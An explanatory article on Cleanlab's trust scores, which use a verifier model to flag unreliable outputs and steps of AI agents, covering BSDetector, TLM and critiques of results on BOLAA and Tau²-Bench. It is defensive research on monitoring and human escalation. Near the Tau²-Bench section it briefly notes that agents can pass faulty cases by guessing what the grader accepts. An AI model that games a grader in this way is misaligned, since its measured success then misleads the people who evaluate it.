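# Jonas Mueller on trust scores for reducing errors in AI agents

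## What a trust score is and how it is computed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools and exchanging messages with a user until a task is complete. In 2025 Jonas Mueller argued that agents fail less often if a second process scores how trustworthy each output is and software acts on the low scores. The software can withhold the output, pass the case to a human or have the agent rewrite it. The largest effect Mueller's company reported, in December 2025, was a cut of up to 50% in the failure rate on a customer-service benchmark.

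That company was Cleanlab, which Mueller co-founded in 2021 and served as chief scientist. He had earlier worked at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and holds a doctorate from MIT. Cleanlab's first products found errors in the datasets that companies use to train AI models. Trust scores apply the same approach to a model's outputs: assume that some are bad, and find an easy way to rank them so that people look at the worst ones first.

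### Steps, tool calls and how one error spreads

In an invented example, a customer asks a shoe shop's support agent to exchange the boots from her last order for a larger size. The agent asks for her email address, looks up her account, opens an order, checks the stock, tells her that the larger size is available and, once she agrees, registers the exchange. Each of these six outputs is a step. Two are messages to the customer, and the other four are tool calls, which are instructions the model writes to make software do something, such as fetch or change a record.

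Suppose the customer has two recent orders and the agent opens the wrong one. Each later step will still look correct in isolation. The stock check succeeds, the message accurately describes the order the agent opened, and the exchange goes through for the wrong boots. The model writes each step from the transcript of everything before it, so later steps build on the early mistake. Some tool calls are also hard to undo. An agent can correct a misleading sentence in its next message, but it can't easily reverse a refund once the money has been sent.

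Errors are more likely in longer tasks. If each step were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, an agent would correctly complete a case requiring 20 correct steps only about 67% of the time. The actual rate may differ because agents sometimes repair their own mistakes and errors cluster in hard cases. Still, because the risk grows with each step, one might want to check steps as they happen as well as the final result.

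### The BSDetector method

The scoring method is older than Mueller's work on agents. Chen and Mueller (2023) introduced it as BSDetector, where "BS" stands for "bad and speculative", in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in its conference proceedings in August 2024. BSDetector only needs to send text to a language model and read the replies. Given a question and the model's answer *y*, it combines two measurements into a score *C* between 0 and 1.

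The measurement that carries most weight is consistency. A model that does not know the answer to a question will tend to give different answers when it gets the question repeatedly. So BSDetector puts the question to the model five more times, at a high "temperature" (a setting that makes the output more random) and with an added instruction to reason step by step, which makes the answers more varied still. It then compares each new answer *yᵢ* with the original. Matching the words would be too strict, since two correct answers can differ in wording. Instead a small, separate classifier estimates the probability *p* that the two answers contradict each other. Because the classifier is sensitive to which answer comes first, it runs again with the order reversed, giving *p′*, and the similarity of the pair is the average:

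*sᵢ* = ½ [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p′*)]

The classifier can go wrong on one-word answers, so Chen and Mueller add a cruder check, *rᵢ*, which is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if they are not:

*oᵢ* = 0.8 *sᵢ* + 0.2 *rᵢ*

The mean of the five values of *oᵢ* is the consistency score, *O*.

The other measurement, self-reflection, catches the case in which a model gives the same nonsensical answer every time. BSDetector shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain. It then asks again, in effect, "are you really sure?" "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and the mean of the two replies is *S*. Chen and Mueller chose this format because models that had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 almost always gave themselves more than 90. The final score is a weighted sum:

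*C* = 0.7 *O* + 0.3 *S*

(In the sentence after this formula, Chen and Mueller describe the 0.7 as a measure of trust in self-reflection, which would fit the other term better. The example below follows the formula.)

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, and the agent's model answers "30 days". All the numbers here are invented.

| Sampled answer | Similarity *sᵢ* | Identical? *rᵢ* | *oᵢ* |
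|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.98 | 1 | 0.984 |
| 30 days | 0.98 | 1 | 0.984 |
| 30 days | 0.98 | 1 | 0.984 |
| 30 days, if unworn | 0.90 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 14 days | 0.05 | 0 | 0.040 |

The mean gives *O* = 0.742. If the model rates its answer as correct on the first question and as uncertain on the second, *S* = 0.75. The trust score is then 0.7 × 0.742 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.74. The operator sets a threshold and withholds any output that scores below it. The answer "30 days" would reach the customer at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

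With only five samples, a single answer can change the score noticeably. If one more of them had been "14 days" instead of "30 days", the score would have dropped to 0.61. Chen and Mueller added self-reflection to catch errors that the model repeats, but the weights limit its effect. If the model gives an identical wrong answer all five times, *O* is close to 1 and the total stays near 0.7, even when the model twice calls the answer incorrect on reflection.

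Still, the combination did much better than its parts. Chen and Mueller measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On grade-school mathematics problems answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, self-reflection alone reached 0.831, a basic version of the consistency check 0.660, and BSDetector 0.951. On commonsense questions, self-reflection reached 0.506, the consistency check 0.583, and BSDetector 0.769. Without the instruction to reason step by step, BSDetector's mathematics result fell to 0.837, while doubling the samples to ten raised it only to 0.961. The contradiction classifier did not always help. On the commonsense questions, a simple count of shared words reached 0.857, better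 than BSDetector's own measure of similarity.

The same scores can also be used to choose between answers. When Chen and Mueller generated five candidate answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 47% to 69% on the mathematics problems and by half a percentage point on the commonsense questions, using about ten times the computation. All of these tests used short questions, most of them with one right answer. An agent, however, may have more than one sensible next step, such as asking the customer to confirm her address or looking up her order, and samples split between the two would look like uncertainty.

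### What Cleanlab's software computes

Cleanlab built this research into a product called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), a layer of software around an existing language model. Athalye, Mueller and colleagues (2024) described it in *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* as combining self-reflection and consistency with probabilistic measures. The probabilistic measures use token probabilities, which a model assigns to each fragment of text as it writes. According to Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM*, TLM considers these probabilities when it generates the answer itself, but not when it scores an answer that another model has written.

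The default settings have changed over time. Cleanlab's pre-GPT-5 documentation for its hosted service lists a default of eight consistency samples plus self-reflection, run on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini. A lower preset takes four samples, and the lowest takes none. At the documented default, scoring a single step takes at least nine model calls, and scoring a 20-step case takes at least 180.

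The later open-source version keeps the same two components and the same default model. Cleanlab's *Config* page also lists an optional evaluation of the prompt, which can contribute to the score. Other defaults changed. The hosted service let the model reason at length while scoring and compared answers with a contradiction classifier. According to Cleanlab's *Types* page, the open-source code sets reasoning effort to "none" and, for ordinary question answering, compares answers statement by statement. Two people who run "TLM at default settings" may therefore be running different procedures.

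The verifier model, which computes the score, can be different from the model that runs the agent, so a small, fast verifier can check a large, slow agent. The extra answers used to measure consistency then come from the verifier, so the score reflects whether the agent's output agrees with what the verifier would have written. A correct step can score badly if the verifier would have got it wrong.

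Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* package page states that TLM requires no labelled examples or specially trained model. TLM also works without token probabilities, which many model providers do not release. But it needs the full prompt that the agent received, including the company's instructions and the conversation so far. Without the returns policy, for example, it cannot check whether "30 days" is right.

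In an example from Cleanlab's documentation for the older hosted version, TLM is given the question of which month comes third in alphabetical order and the answer "August". It returned a score of 0.03 and the explanation "Found alternate plausible response: December", which is the correct answer.

### Why "trust" and not "confidence"

In a footnote to *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (March 2026), Goh and Mueller explain that their aim is to detect errors. They avoid the word "confidence" partly because many people take it to mean token probabilities, and partly because it suggests calibration. If a score were calibrated, 70% of the outputs that received 0.7 would be correct. Mueller does not promise this for trust scores, so a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right.

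Error detection requires only that trust scores rank outputs well. Squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, so the scores could no longer be read as probabilities, but the outputs would stay in the same order and AUROC would not change. Chen and Mueller used AUROC in 2023 under the heading "calibration of uncertainty estimates", and Athalye and colleagues still advertised "better-calibrated" scores in 2024. The narrower wording of 2026 better fits what Mueller and his co-authors had been measuring.

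Anyone running an agent therefore has to set the threshold using their own data. Cleanlab's FAQ treats scores below 0.7 as low and above 0.9 as high, but adds that this depends on the use, and Cleanlab's *Quickstart* guide offers 0.7 only as a sample value. Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* guide warns against comparing the size of scores across presets, since only the ranking is comparable. Correct outputs can also score low, either because the model tends to get similar questions wrong or because the request has no single right answer. According to Cleanlab's *Python API Reference for the Trustworthy Language Model*, a variant of TLM does calibrate its scores, but it needs outputs that people have already rated.

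CONSTRUCT, the method in Goh and Mueller's paper, scores structured outputs, meaning outputs with named fields, such as the vendor, date and amount from an invoice. A tool call has a similar structure. CONSTRUCT sends five differently worded requests to the verifier model, in parallel to keep the delay short, and does not generate alternative answers. Some requests ask for a score for the whole output, some ask for a score for each field, and some ask the verifier to list suspicious fields before it scores the whole output. CONSTRUCT combines the field scores into a score for the whole output with a harmonic mean, which one low field score lowers much more than it would an ordinary average. For fields scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.16 and 0.03, the harmonic mean is about 0.10 and the ordinary average is 0.54. The overall trust score is the ordinary average of the whole-output scores.

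Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets that they had assembled or corrected themselves. With GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier, it detected errors in the outputs of larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, better than the alternatives they tried. This is some evidence that a verifier can be useful even if it is less capable than the model it checks, at least when the task is extracting data from documents.

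### The software and the company since December 2025

TLM began as a paid service that ran through Cleanlab's servers. The public code repository, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), dates from 17 December 2025 and has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use and modify the code, including commercially. Users of this version supply their own access key for a model provider and pay that provider for the extra calls.

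Six weeks later, on 28 January, Northcutt (2026) announced in *Letter from the CEO* that Handshake had bought Cleanlab. Handshake runs a careers network for graduates and sells human-labelled data to AI developers. According to TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*, Handshake bought the company mainly to hire its staff, and nine employees moved to Handshake's research organisation, including Mueller and his two co-founders, Curtis Northcutt and Anish Athalye. The companies did not disclose the terms.

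Northcutt wrote that the team's "singular focus" would now be data for training frontier models. He presented this as the same work on reliability, done before a model makes a mistake. In the letter, he promised that Cleanlab's older data-cleaning package would remain open source but made no specific commitment about TLM. The code for CONSTRUCT, published under Cleanlab's name two months after the sale, is in the TLM repository.

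## Withholding an agent's final answer when its score is low

The simplest way to use a trust score is to check only the agent's final answer. If the answer scores below a threshold, the user gets a stock reply such as "I'm not sure", or a human takes over. The agent itself doesn't change, so an operator can add the check to an existing product with little new code. But the check can't make the agent right more often. It helps only by withholding wrong answers, and it may also withhold correct ones.

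A tutorial from Cleanlab applies the check to an airline's support agent. A customer asks about the "five" discount plan, and the agent's tool returns a heading with nothing under it. The agent invents an offer of 5% off all flights, which TLM scores at 0.43. Another customer asks whether there is a health advisory for Basel. The tool returns a warning about petty crime, which the agent presents as a health advisory in an answer that scores 0.72. A vague, made-up description of what a travel insurer covers scores 0.81, and a correct answer about refunds scores 0.98.

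The tutorial withholds every answer that scores below 0.9, which stops all three bad answers. A threshold of 0.8 would let the insurance answer through. A threshold of 0.6, the default in NVIDIA's software for running TLM checks, would also let the health advisory through.

Lim and Kong (2025), in *Prevent Hallucinated Responses from any AI Agent*, suggest two other options: running the agent again with a revised prompt, or logging the incident so that engineers can improve the tools. Logging matters in the discount case because the agent will keep failing on that question until someone repairs the tool.

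Checking the answer first also makes the user wait. Cleanlab's FAQ suggests showing the answer as the model writes it and adding the score afterwards, but then the software can only attach a warning to an answer the user has already read. A check on the final answer also comes too late when the agent can issue refunds or change bookings, because the agent acts before it reports what it did. For such agents, Cleanlab recommends scoring every step.

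### The BOLAA study of August 2025

Lim and Mueller (2025), in *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures*, tested the final-answer check on agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They took the questions and agent designs from a benchmark that Liu, Yao and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in *BOLAA* (2023). Liu and colleagues drew 300 questions at random from HotPotQA, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. HotPotQA is built around questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. At each step, an agent can search for an article, look up a phrase or finish with an answer.

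One question asks where the form of music played by the German band Die Rhöner Säuwäntzt originated. The agent correctly identified the style as skiffle-blues, which comes from the United States, but placed its origin in the Rhön Mountains in Germany, where the band has its roots. TLM gave the answer a score of 0.325, below the study's threshold of 0.8, so the check would have withheld it.

TLM scored the agents' responses without access to the benchmark's answers. A language model then graded each response against the known answer, following instructions that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues had instead used F1, a measure of how many words two answers share, which gives a correct answer a lower score if it is written as a full sentence. A grading model can recognise a correct answer in different wording, but it can also make mistakes.

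Lim and Mueller sorted the outcomes into four categories:

- *Correct*: the agent gave an answer and the grader accepted it.
- *Incorrect*: the agent gave an answer and the grader rejected it.
- *Not attempted*: the agent declined to answer, or its answer scored below 0.8.
- *Halted*: the agent passed the limit of ten steps without producing an answer.

The check moves answers from the first two categories to the third. It doesn't affect halted runs, because they leave no answer to score. The table shows the reduction in incorrect answers for each design.

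| Design | How the agent works | Cut in incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Chooses each action directly, with no written reasoning and no worked examples in its prompt | 56.2% |
| ReAct (zero-shot) | Writes out its reasoning before each action, with no worked examples | 55.8% |
| ReAct (few-shot) | Writes out its reasoning before each action, with worked examples | 15.7% |
| PlanAct | Writes a full plan before it starts, with worked examples | 24.5% |
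| PlanReAct | Writes a plan, then reasons before each action, with worked examples | 10.0% |

The check removed more than half of the wrong answers from the two agent designs without worked examples, and at most a quarter from the three with them. Lim and Mueller do not explain the difference. Five designs are too few to show that the examples caused it, especially since the designs differ in other ways.

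The text of the article gives only relative cuts in errors, not the starting error rates, and leaves each agent's performance to charts. If, hypothetically, Act began with 40% of its answers wrong and PlanReAct with 15%, the reported cuts would bring them down to 17.5% and 13.5%. PlanReAct would still make fewer errors despite its much smaller improvement, which would amount to four or five answers on 300 questions.

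The 2023 results can't be used to fill in the missing rates, because the ranking of the designs depended on the model. With Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, Liu and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.356 for few-shot ReAct and 0.142 for PlanAct. They blamed the planning, saying that an agent that plans before it has looked anything up tends to make things up. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, the plain Act design scored highest, at 0.334.

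Lim and Mueller do not say in their text which model ran their agents. The sample command in the study's code, Cleanlab's *TrustworthyAgentLite*, uses GPT-4.1 mini, which is also TLM's documented default verifier. If the full study used the same settings, the same model wrote and checked the answers. The code records a trust score for each of an agent's outputs, but the reported error reductions depend only on the final answer's score.

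### Errors avoided and correct answers lost

A cut in wrong answers means little without the number of correct answers lost. Someone who withheld 56% of Act's answers at random would also remove about 56% of the wrong ones, along with 56% of the right ones. A useful score has to remove a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The body of Lim and Mueller's article does not say how many correct answers the threshold removed, and it does not compare TLM with random withholding or with simply asking the model to rate its own answer. (They mention additional studies in an appendix.)

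An earlier test on a plain language model, without tools, shows the trade-off more clearly. In *Automatically Reduce Incorrect LLM Responses across OpenAI's SimpleQA Benchmark via Trustworthiness Scoring*, Goh and Mueller (2024) put more than 4,000 short factual questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the same model as the verifier. OpenAI designed the questions to be hard, and GPT-4o got most of them wrong. Goh and Mueller report that a threshold of 0.8 cut incorrect answers by "over 84%" and correct ones by "under 50%". The last row of the table gives approximate rates based on those two figures.

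| Threshold | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 58.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 39.2% | 56.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | about 20% | about 9% | about 71% |

Withholding answers with low scores clearly beat withholding them at random here. At a threshold of 0.25, over 95% of the withheld answers were wrong, so the check withheld very few correct answers, but it missed nearly all the errors. At 0.8, it removed most of the errors and almost half of the correct answers. Goh and Mueller acknowledge that a model that abstains this often would be of little use, and they recommend the method for applications that are already close to good enough.

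The remaining errors can also be counted either as a share of all questions or as a share of the answers shown to users. At a threshold of 0.8, about 9% of all questions got a wrong answer. But GPT-4o answered only about 29% of the questions, so roughly three in ten of the answers a user would have seen were wrong. An operator who promises "an error rate under 10%" should say which rate they mean.

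### Choosing a threshold for a 5% error limit

Lim and Mueller chose 0.8 only as an example. They suggest that a company decide what error rate it can accept, say 5%, and then use test questions with known answers to find a threshold that meets it. They did this for all five agents and concluded that limiting errors this way did not reduce the agents' helpfulness "too severely". The text doesn't give the thresholds or the number of correct answers withheld.

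In an invented example, a company's agent answers 160 of 200 test questions correctly and 40 incorrectly. The company scores all 200 answers and counts how many it would show users at each of several thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
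| 0.6 | 154 | 24 | 22 | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.7 | 148 | 16 | 36 | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 136 | 10 | 54 | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 104 | 4 | 92 | 2.0% | 3.7% |

If the limit applies to all questions, the company should choose 0.8, the lowest threshold in the table that meets it. A higher one would withhold more correct answers than necessary. If the limit applies to the answers that customers see, the company needs 0.9 or a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9.

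Each increase in the threshold withholds more answers for every error it stops. Going from no threshold to 0.6 withholds 22 answers and stops 16 errors. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 withholds another 38 answers and stops only six more errors. If a human handles every withheld question, that last increase saves money only when a wrong answer costs the company more than about six times as much as a human reply. A wrong answer might cost that much when the question is about medicines, but probably not when it is about shop opening hours.

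The company should then test its chosen threshold on fresh questions. It picked 0.8 because ten wrong answers got through at that threshold, which was partly luck. Two wrong answers might have scored 0.79, for example, and could as easily have scored 0.81. The more thresholds the company tries on the same 200 questions, the more likely it is to pick one that suits those questions and does worse on new ones. Cleanlab notes that scores also vary between runs. In their text, Lim and Mueller do not mention checking their 5% thresholds on a second set of questions.

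Even on fresh questions, a sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. If the company finds an error rate *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, this comes to three percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. With the 300 questions in the BOLAA set, the margin would be about 2.5 points. The company would need about 1,800 questions to reduce it to one point.

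A company that must stay under 5% should therefore aim lower. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, it would have to see no more than four wrong answers in 200 fresh cases. In the invented example, it would need a result like the one at a threshold of 0.9, where 56 of the 160 correct answers never reach a customer. The fresh cases must also resemble the questions customers will ask. If the company launches a new product or changes the agent's model, it should test the threshold again.

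Lim and Mueller recommend withholding low-scoring answers when a company needs tight control over errors. They say the method is probably unsuitable for a product that must always answer, even if many of its answers are wrong. Their example is the general-purpose consumer chatbot, whose maker, they argue, has an incentive to make it seem extremely helpful. A customer-service desk can more easily tolerate an agent that sometimes declines to answer, if it has enough staff to handle those questions.

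## Scoring every step of a customer-service agent

Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, scored every step of a customer-service agent before the tool ran or the customer saw the message. They tested two responses to a low score, handing the case to a human and having the agent rewrite the step. Their cases came from Tau²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. It is hard to judge the result without knowing how the benchmark works and what its flaws are.

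### How Tau²-Bench works

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes 279 cases: 115 in retail, 50 in airline support and 114 in telecom support. Most of the team worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In each case the agent gets a policy document, tools for reading and changing the company's records, and a customer with a problem. Another language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants.

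In the telecom cases, the customer has tools too. If a phone has no mobile data, the agent can look up the customer's plan and turn on roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. The agent has to talk the customer through those steps.

The benchmark grades agents mainly on the final result. In retail and airline cases, software checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state and whether the agent told the customer what the case requires. In telecom cases, it tests whether the service works. An agent can still pass after making an unnecessary look-up, since that leaves the database unchanged. If it refunds the wrong order, it fails however well it explains itself. Huang and Mueller used the benchmark's simplest measure, pass^1, the average success rate on a single attempt. Stricter measures count a case as solved only if the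 agent succeeds in several separate runs.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes, and some make success impossible even if the agent's steps are rewritten. Reviewers who checked samples of the conversations for Barres and colleagues found such errors in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones.

### Faulty answer keys and saturation

Some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the airline and retail cases for Amazon. In one airline case, the answer key requires the agent to send a $150 voucher for a delayed flight. The policy allows a voucher only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither, so an agent that obeys the policy fails. Other cases leave out information the agent needs. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file,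 and the grader accepts only one.

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such errors capped scores at roughly 70% on airline cases and 92% on retail cases. They audited the original τ-Bench, but Tau²-Bench inherited the faulty cases. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 cases in the original airline set have known problems.

GPT-5 solved 45.3% of the original airline cases and 78.9% of the corrected ones, with no change to the agent. Correcting the cases thus cut its measured failure rate by 61%, more than the biggest cut Huang and Mueller report from trust scores.

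Correcting the test cases can also change how useful a safeguard appears. Cuadron and colleagues tested their own safeguard, which among other things requires the customer to confirm any step that would change a record. With GPT-5, it raised airline success by 17.3 percentage points on the original cases but only 3.1 points on the corrected ones. With the other two models, the gain was larger on the corrected cases. A result from the original airline cases could therefore be too high or too low.

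Sierra later released a new version with more than 75 fixes based on the Amazon audit, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. Barres's website dates the release to 18 March 2026. Huang and Mueller published in December 2025, so they tested their agents on the uncorrected cases.

Agents have little room left to improve on the old benchmark, at least in retail. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* page, which collects developers' self-reported scores, listed a best result of 91.9% in May 2026, almost exactly at the estimated ceiling. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry marks the whole benchmark as saturated. The airline results are less clear, because the best score on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Airline* page in May was 76.5%, above the supposed limit of 70%. An agent can sometimes pass a faulty case by guessing which credit card the grader accepts or by making the same mistake as the answer key, and newer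 tests may include some of the corrections. A retail agent that scores 92% on the old cases has few genuine errors left for a trust score to catch.

### Escalation at the first low score

Huang and Mueller ran their main tests with GPT-5 as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the customer. In a separate set of tests, GPT-4.1 mini played both roles. TLM used GPT-4.1 mini as its verifier throughout, so a weaker model checked a stronger one in the main tests, and GPT-4.1 mini checked its own output in the separate set.

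Their escalation procedure works like this:

1. The agent's model writes a step.
2. TLM scores the step before it takes effect.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the software runs the tool or sends the message, and the agent carries on.
4. The first time a score falls below the threshold, the software passes the whole case to a human.

A human who takes over at step 12 may inherit a half-finished case, since the agent's first 11 steps have already taken effect.

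Huang and Mueller judge this procedure by the failure rate among the cases that stay with the agent. In a made-up example, an agent that would fail 20 of 100 cases hands over 30, including 14 of those it would have failed. It then fails 6 of the 70 cases it keeps, so the failure rate falls from 20% to about 9%.

| | Without escalation | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handed to a human | 0 | 30 |
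| Cases the agent solves | 80 | 64 |
| Cases the agent fails | 20 | 6 |
| Failure rate among cases the agent keeps | 20% | 8.6% |

The failure rate drops by 57%, but the agent solves 16 fewer cases on its own. The company pays for 30 human conversations to avoid 14 failures, or about two per failure. That could be worth the money for an airline whose agent would otherwise cancel the wrong flights, but perhaps not for a shop whose customers mostly ask where their parcels are.

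Escalating 30 cases at random would have left the failure rate at about 20%, so a lower rate among the remaining cases suggests that the escalated ones were riskier than average.

The rate is not much use, though, without the share of cases escalated, which Huang and Mueller do not give in their text. If the agent had handed over 90 of its 100 cases and failed one of the other ten, its failure rate would have halved from 20% to 10%, but it would have solved only nine cases.

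False alarms could push the share up quickly, because a case has to get through the check at every step. Suppose TLM wrongly flags 2% of good steps, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one step in a faultless 15-step case is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

About 26% of such cases would go to a human for no reason. To keep that share under 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one step in 300. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in unusual cases, which would reduce the number of customers affected. Flagging a step that is wrong can also be needless if the error is a redundant look-up that would have done no harm.

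One way to reduce the problem is to score fewer steps. Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14–18% of steps changed a record, which is two or three steps in a 15-step case. At the same 2% rate, checking only those steps would needlessly escalate 4–6% of faultless cases. But it would let through false statements to customers and early mistakes that lead to a bad change later.

Huang and Mueller write that lower thresholds reduced the failure rate more, "as expected", but most likely they meant to write "higher". Under their rule, which the caption to their chart repeats, a score below the threshold leads to escalation. A step that scores 0.75 triggers escalation at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.7, so lowering the threshold leaves more doubtful cases with the agent and should reduce the failure rate less. The failure rate could still fall if the agent would solve most of the extra cases,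 but then the scores would be ranking those cases badly, which nobody would expect in advance.

### Message revision

Message revision is meant to help the agent solve more cases without human involvement, which escalation can't do. When a step scores below the threshold, the software sends the agent's model the same input again, plus a note containing the original step, a warning that it is untrustworthy and TLM's explanation of why. The model then writes a new version, which replaces the original only if TLM scores it higher.

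The agent can use a rewrite that scores below the threshold. If the original scored 0.30 and the rewrite 0.35, the agent would use the rewrite, though either score might have sent the case to a human under the escalation procedure. Revision never stops the agent from acting, so a company worried about wrong refunds would still need a way to block them.

In one of the post's examples, a customer wants to swap an item for a wool overcoat or a peacoat. The agent starts to look up a fleece jacket. TLM gives the tool call a low score, and the agent instead tells the customer that no coats are available but some fleece jackets are. The original agent had failed this case, but a copy of it with revision succeeded.

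In the other two examples the low-scoring steps are also look-ups. One agent requests the details of several orders at once, against an instruction to make one call at a time, and another fetches customer details that it doesn't need. It is a little surprising that these steps decided the outcome. When Cuadron and colleagues compared GPT-5's runs with reference solutions, each extra or missing step that changed a record went with 65% lower odds of success in retail and 87% lower odds in airline. Extra or missing look-ups made no clear difference. (They counted steps and ignored what was in them, so looking up the wrong jacket could still matter if the agent went on to order it.)

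The copies with revision may also have done better by chance. Suppose an agent solves a particular case half the time. When it fails, a fresh run without any trust score still has an even chance of succeeding, so revision will not explain every case where the original failed and the revised copy succeeded.

The overall success rates avoid this selection problem, and Huang and Mueller report that revision raised GPT-5's success rate in all three domains. But revision gives the agent another attempt at the step, a warning, an explanation and a choice between two versions, so the improvement may not depend on the trust score. To test this, one could have the agent rewrite the same number of randomly chosen steps, with a general instruction to check its work. If that helped as much, a company could save the cost of scoring. Huang and Mueller's text doesn't include this comparison, or one with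 simply asking for the step again. The score plausibly contributes something, since in Chen and Mueller's earlier work, picking the highest-scoring of five answers improved accuracy on mathematics problems.

A rewrite can also pass the rule for choosing between versions without being better. TLM's scores vary from run to run, so some steps fall below the threshold by chance. A rewrite of the same quality will tend to score higher because the original's score was unusually low. The share of rewrites that the software accepts would therefore be a poor measure of how many are better.

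### What "up to 50%" refers to

Huang and Mueller write that trust scoring with simple fallbacks "cuts agent failure rates by up to 50%", the only figure in their text for the size of the effect. They show the individual rates in charts, and they don't specify a procedure, domain, agent model or threshold in that sentence. The figure probably describes escalation, because they assess escalation by its failure rate and revision by its success rate. But it could also describe revision, since a rise in success from 80% to 90% is also a 50% cut in failures.

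If revision halved a failure rate of 20%, the agent would help ten more customers in every hundred. But if escalation halved it, the agent would probably help fewer customers than before, and the company would need staff to handle the escalated cases.

The 50% figure is also the best of several results, as "up to" indicates. Three domains, two agent models and two procedures make 12 combinations, before counting the different thresholds. The best of a dozen noisy results will usually look worse when someone repeats the test. GPT-5 reportedly improved in every domain under both procedures, which is better evidence that the method helps than the 50% figure is of how much it helps.

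The noise could be considerable, especially in the airline domain. Suppose an agent failed 20 of the 50 airline cases without revision and 10 with it. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.175

The failure rate would have fallen by 20 percentage points, give or take 17.5, so the true improvement could be anywhere from 2.5 to 37.5 points. The margin would be even wider under escalation, because fewer cases remain to be counted. Running each case several times helps narrow the margin. Barres and colleagues ran every case four times, and Cuadron and colleagues averaged three runs to reduce the variance. Huang and Mueller don't give a number of runs or a margin of error in their text.

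### Longer cases and the escalation result

Even a precise measurement of the escalation effect could mislead, because longer cases are harder and also have more steps that could receive a low score. In the telecom domain, Barres and colleagues found that success fell as the number of required actions grew, and was close to zero above seven actions for the two models they examined. A check that tends to remove long cases will therefore lower the failure rate among the rest, even if its scores don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

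Suppose half of an agent's cases take five steps and fail 10% of the time, and the other half take 25 steps and fail 30% of the time, so 20% of all cases fail. Suppose also that a random-number generator replaces TLM and flags 3% of all steps.

| | Short cases | Long cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cases with no flagged step | 42.9 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
| Failures among them | 4.3 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
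| Failure rate | 10% | 30% | 17% |

The failure rate falls from 20% to 17%, a cut of about 15%, even though the flags are meaningless. With these numbers, case length would explain only a modest part of a 50% cut. It would explain more if long cases were much harder than short ones, as they seem to be in telecom.

If the method sends risky cases to people mainly because those cases are longer, an operator could get the same benefit by counting steps, which is free. Huang and Mueller could separate the effect of length from that of the trust scores by comparing cases of similar length, or by flagging random steps at the same rate as TLM. They describe neither test in their text.

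### Repeating the study

Cleanlab's post links to a code repository that, according to Huang and Mueller, reproduces all of their results. An outsider could use it to count the escalations, repeat the runs and add a comparison with random flags, which would fill most of the gaps in the text.

Repeating the experiment exactly is harder now than it was in December 2025. Huang and Mueller ran TLM at its default settings two weeks before Cleanlab created its public repository, and the open-source defaults differ from those of the older hosted service. The benchmark has also changed. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running AI benchmarks, still explains how to install the old Tau²-Bench as version 0.2.0, and warns that it can't share an environment with the corrected release. Running the agents on both versions would show how much of the improvement remains with the corrected answer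 keys.

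## How the claims compare with other research on agent reliability

In 2026 several research groups studied whether an agent's uncertainty can be used to predict its failures, and some of them used Tau²-Bench, the same customer-service benchmark as Cleanlab. They tested scores other than TLM, so their results apply more to trust scores in general than to Cleanlab's product. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) covers TLM, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the verifier, but it tests only single answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents, not agents that take many steps.

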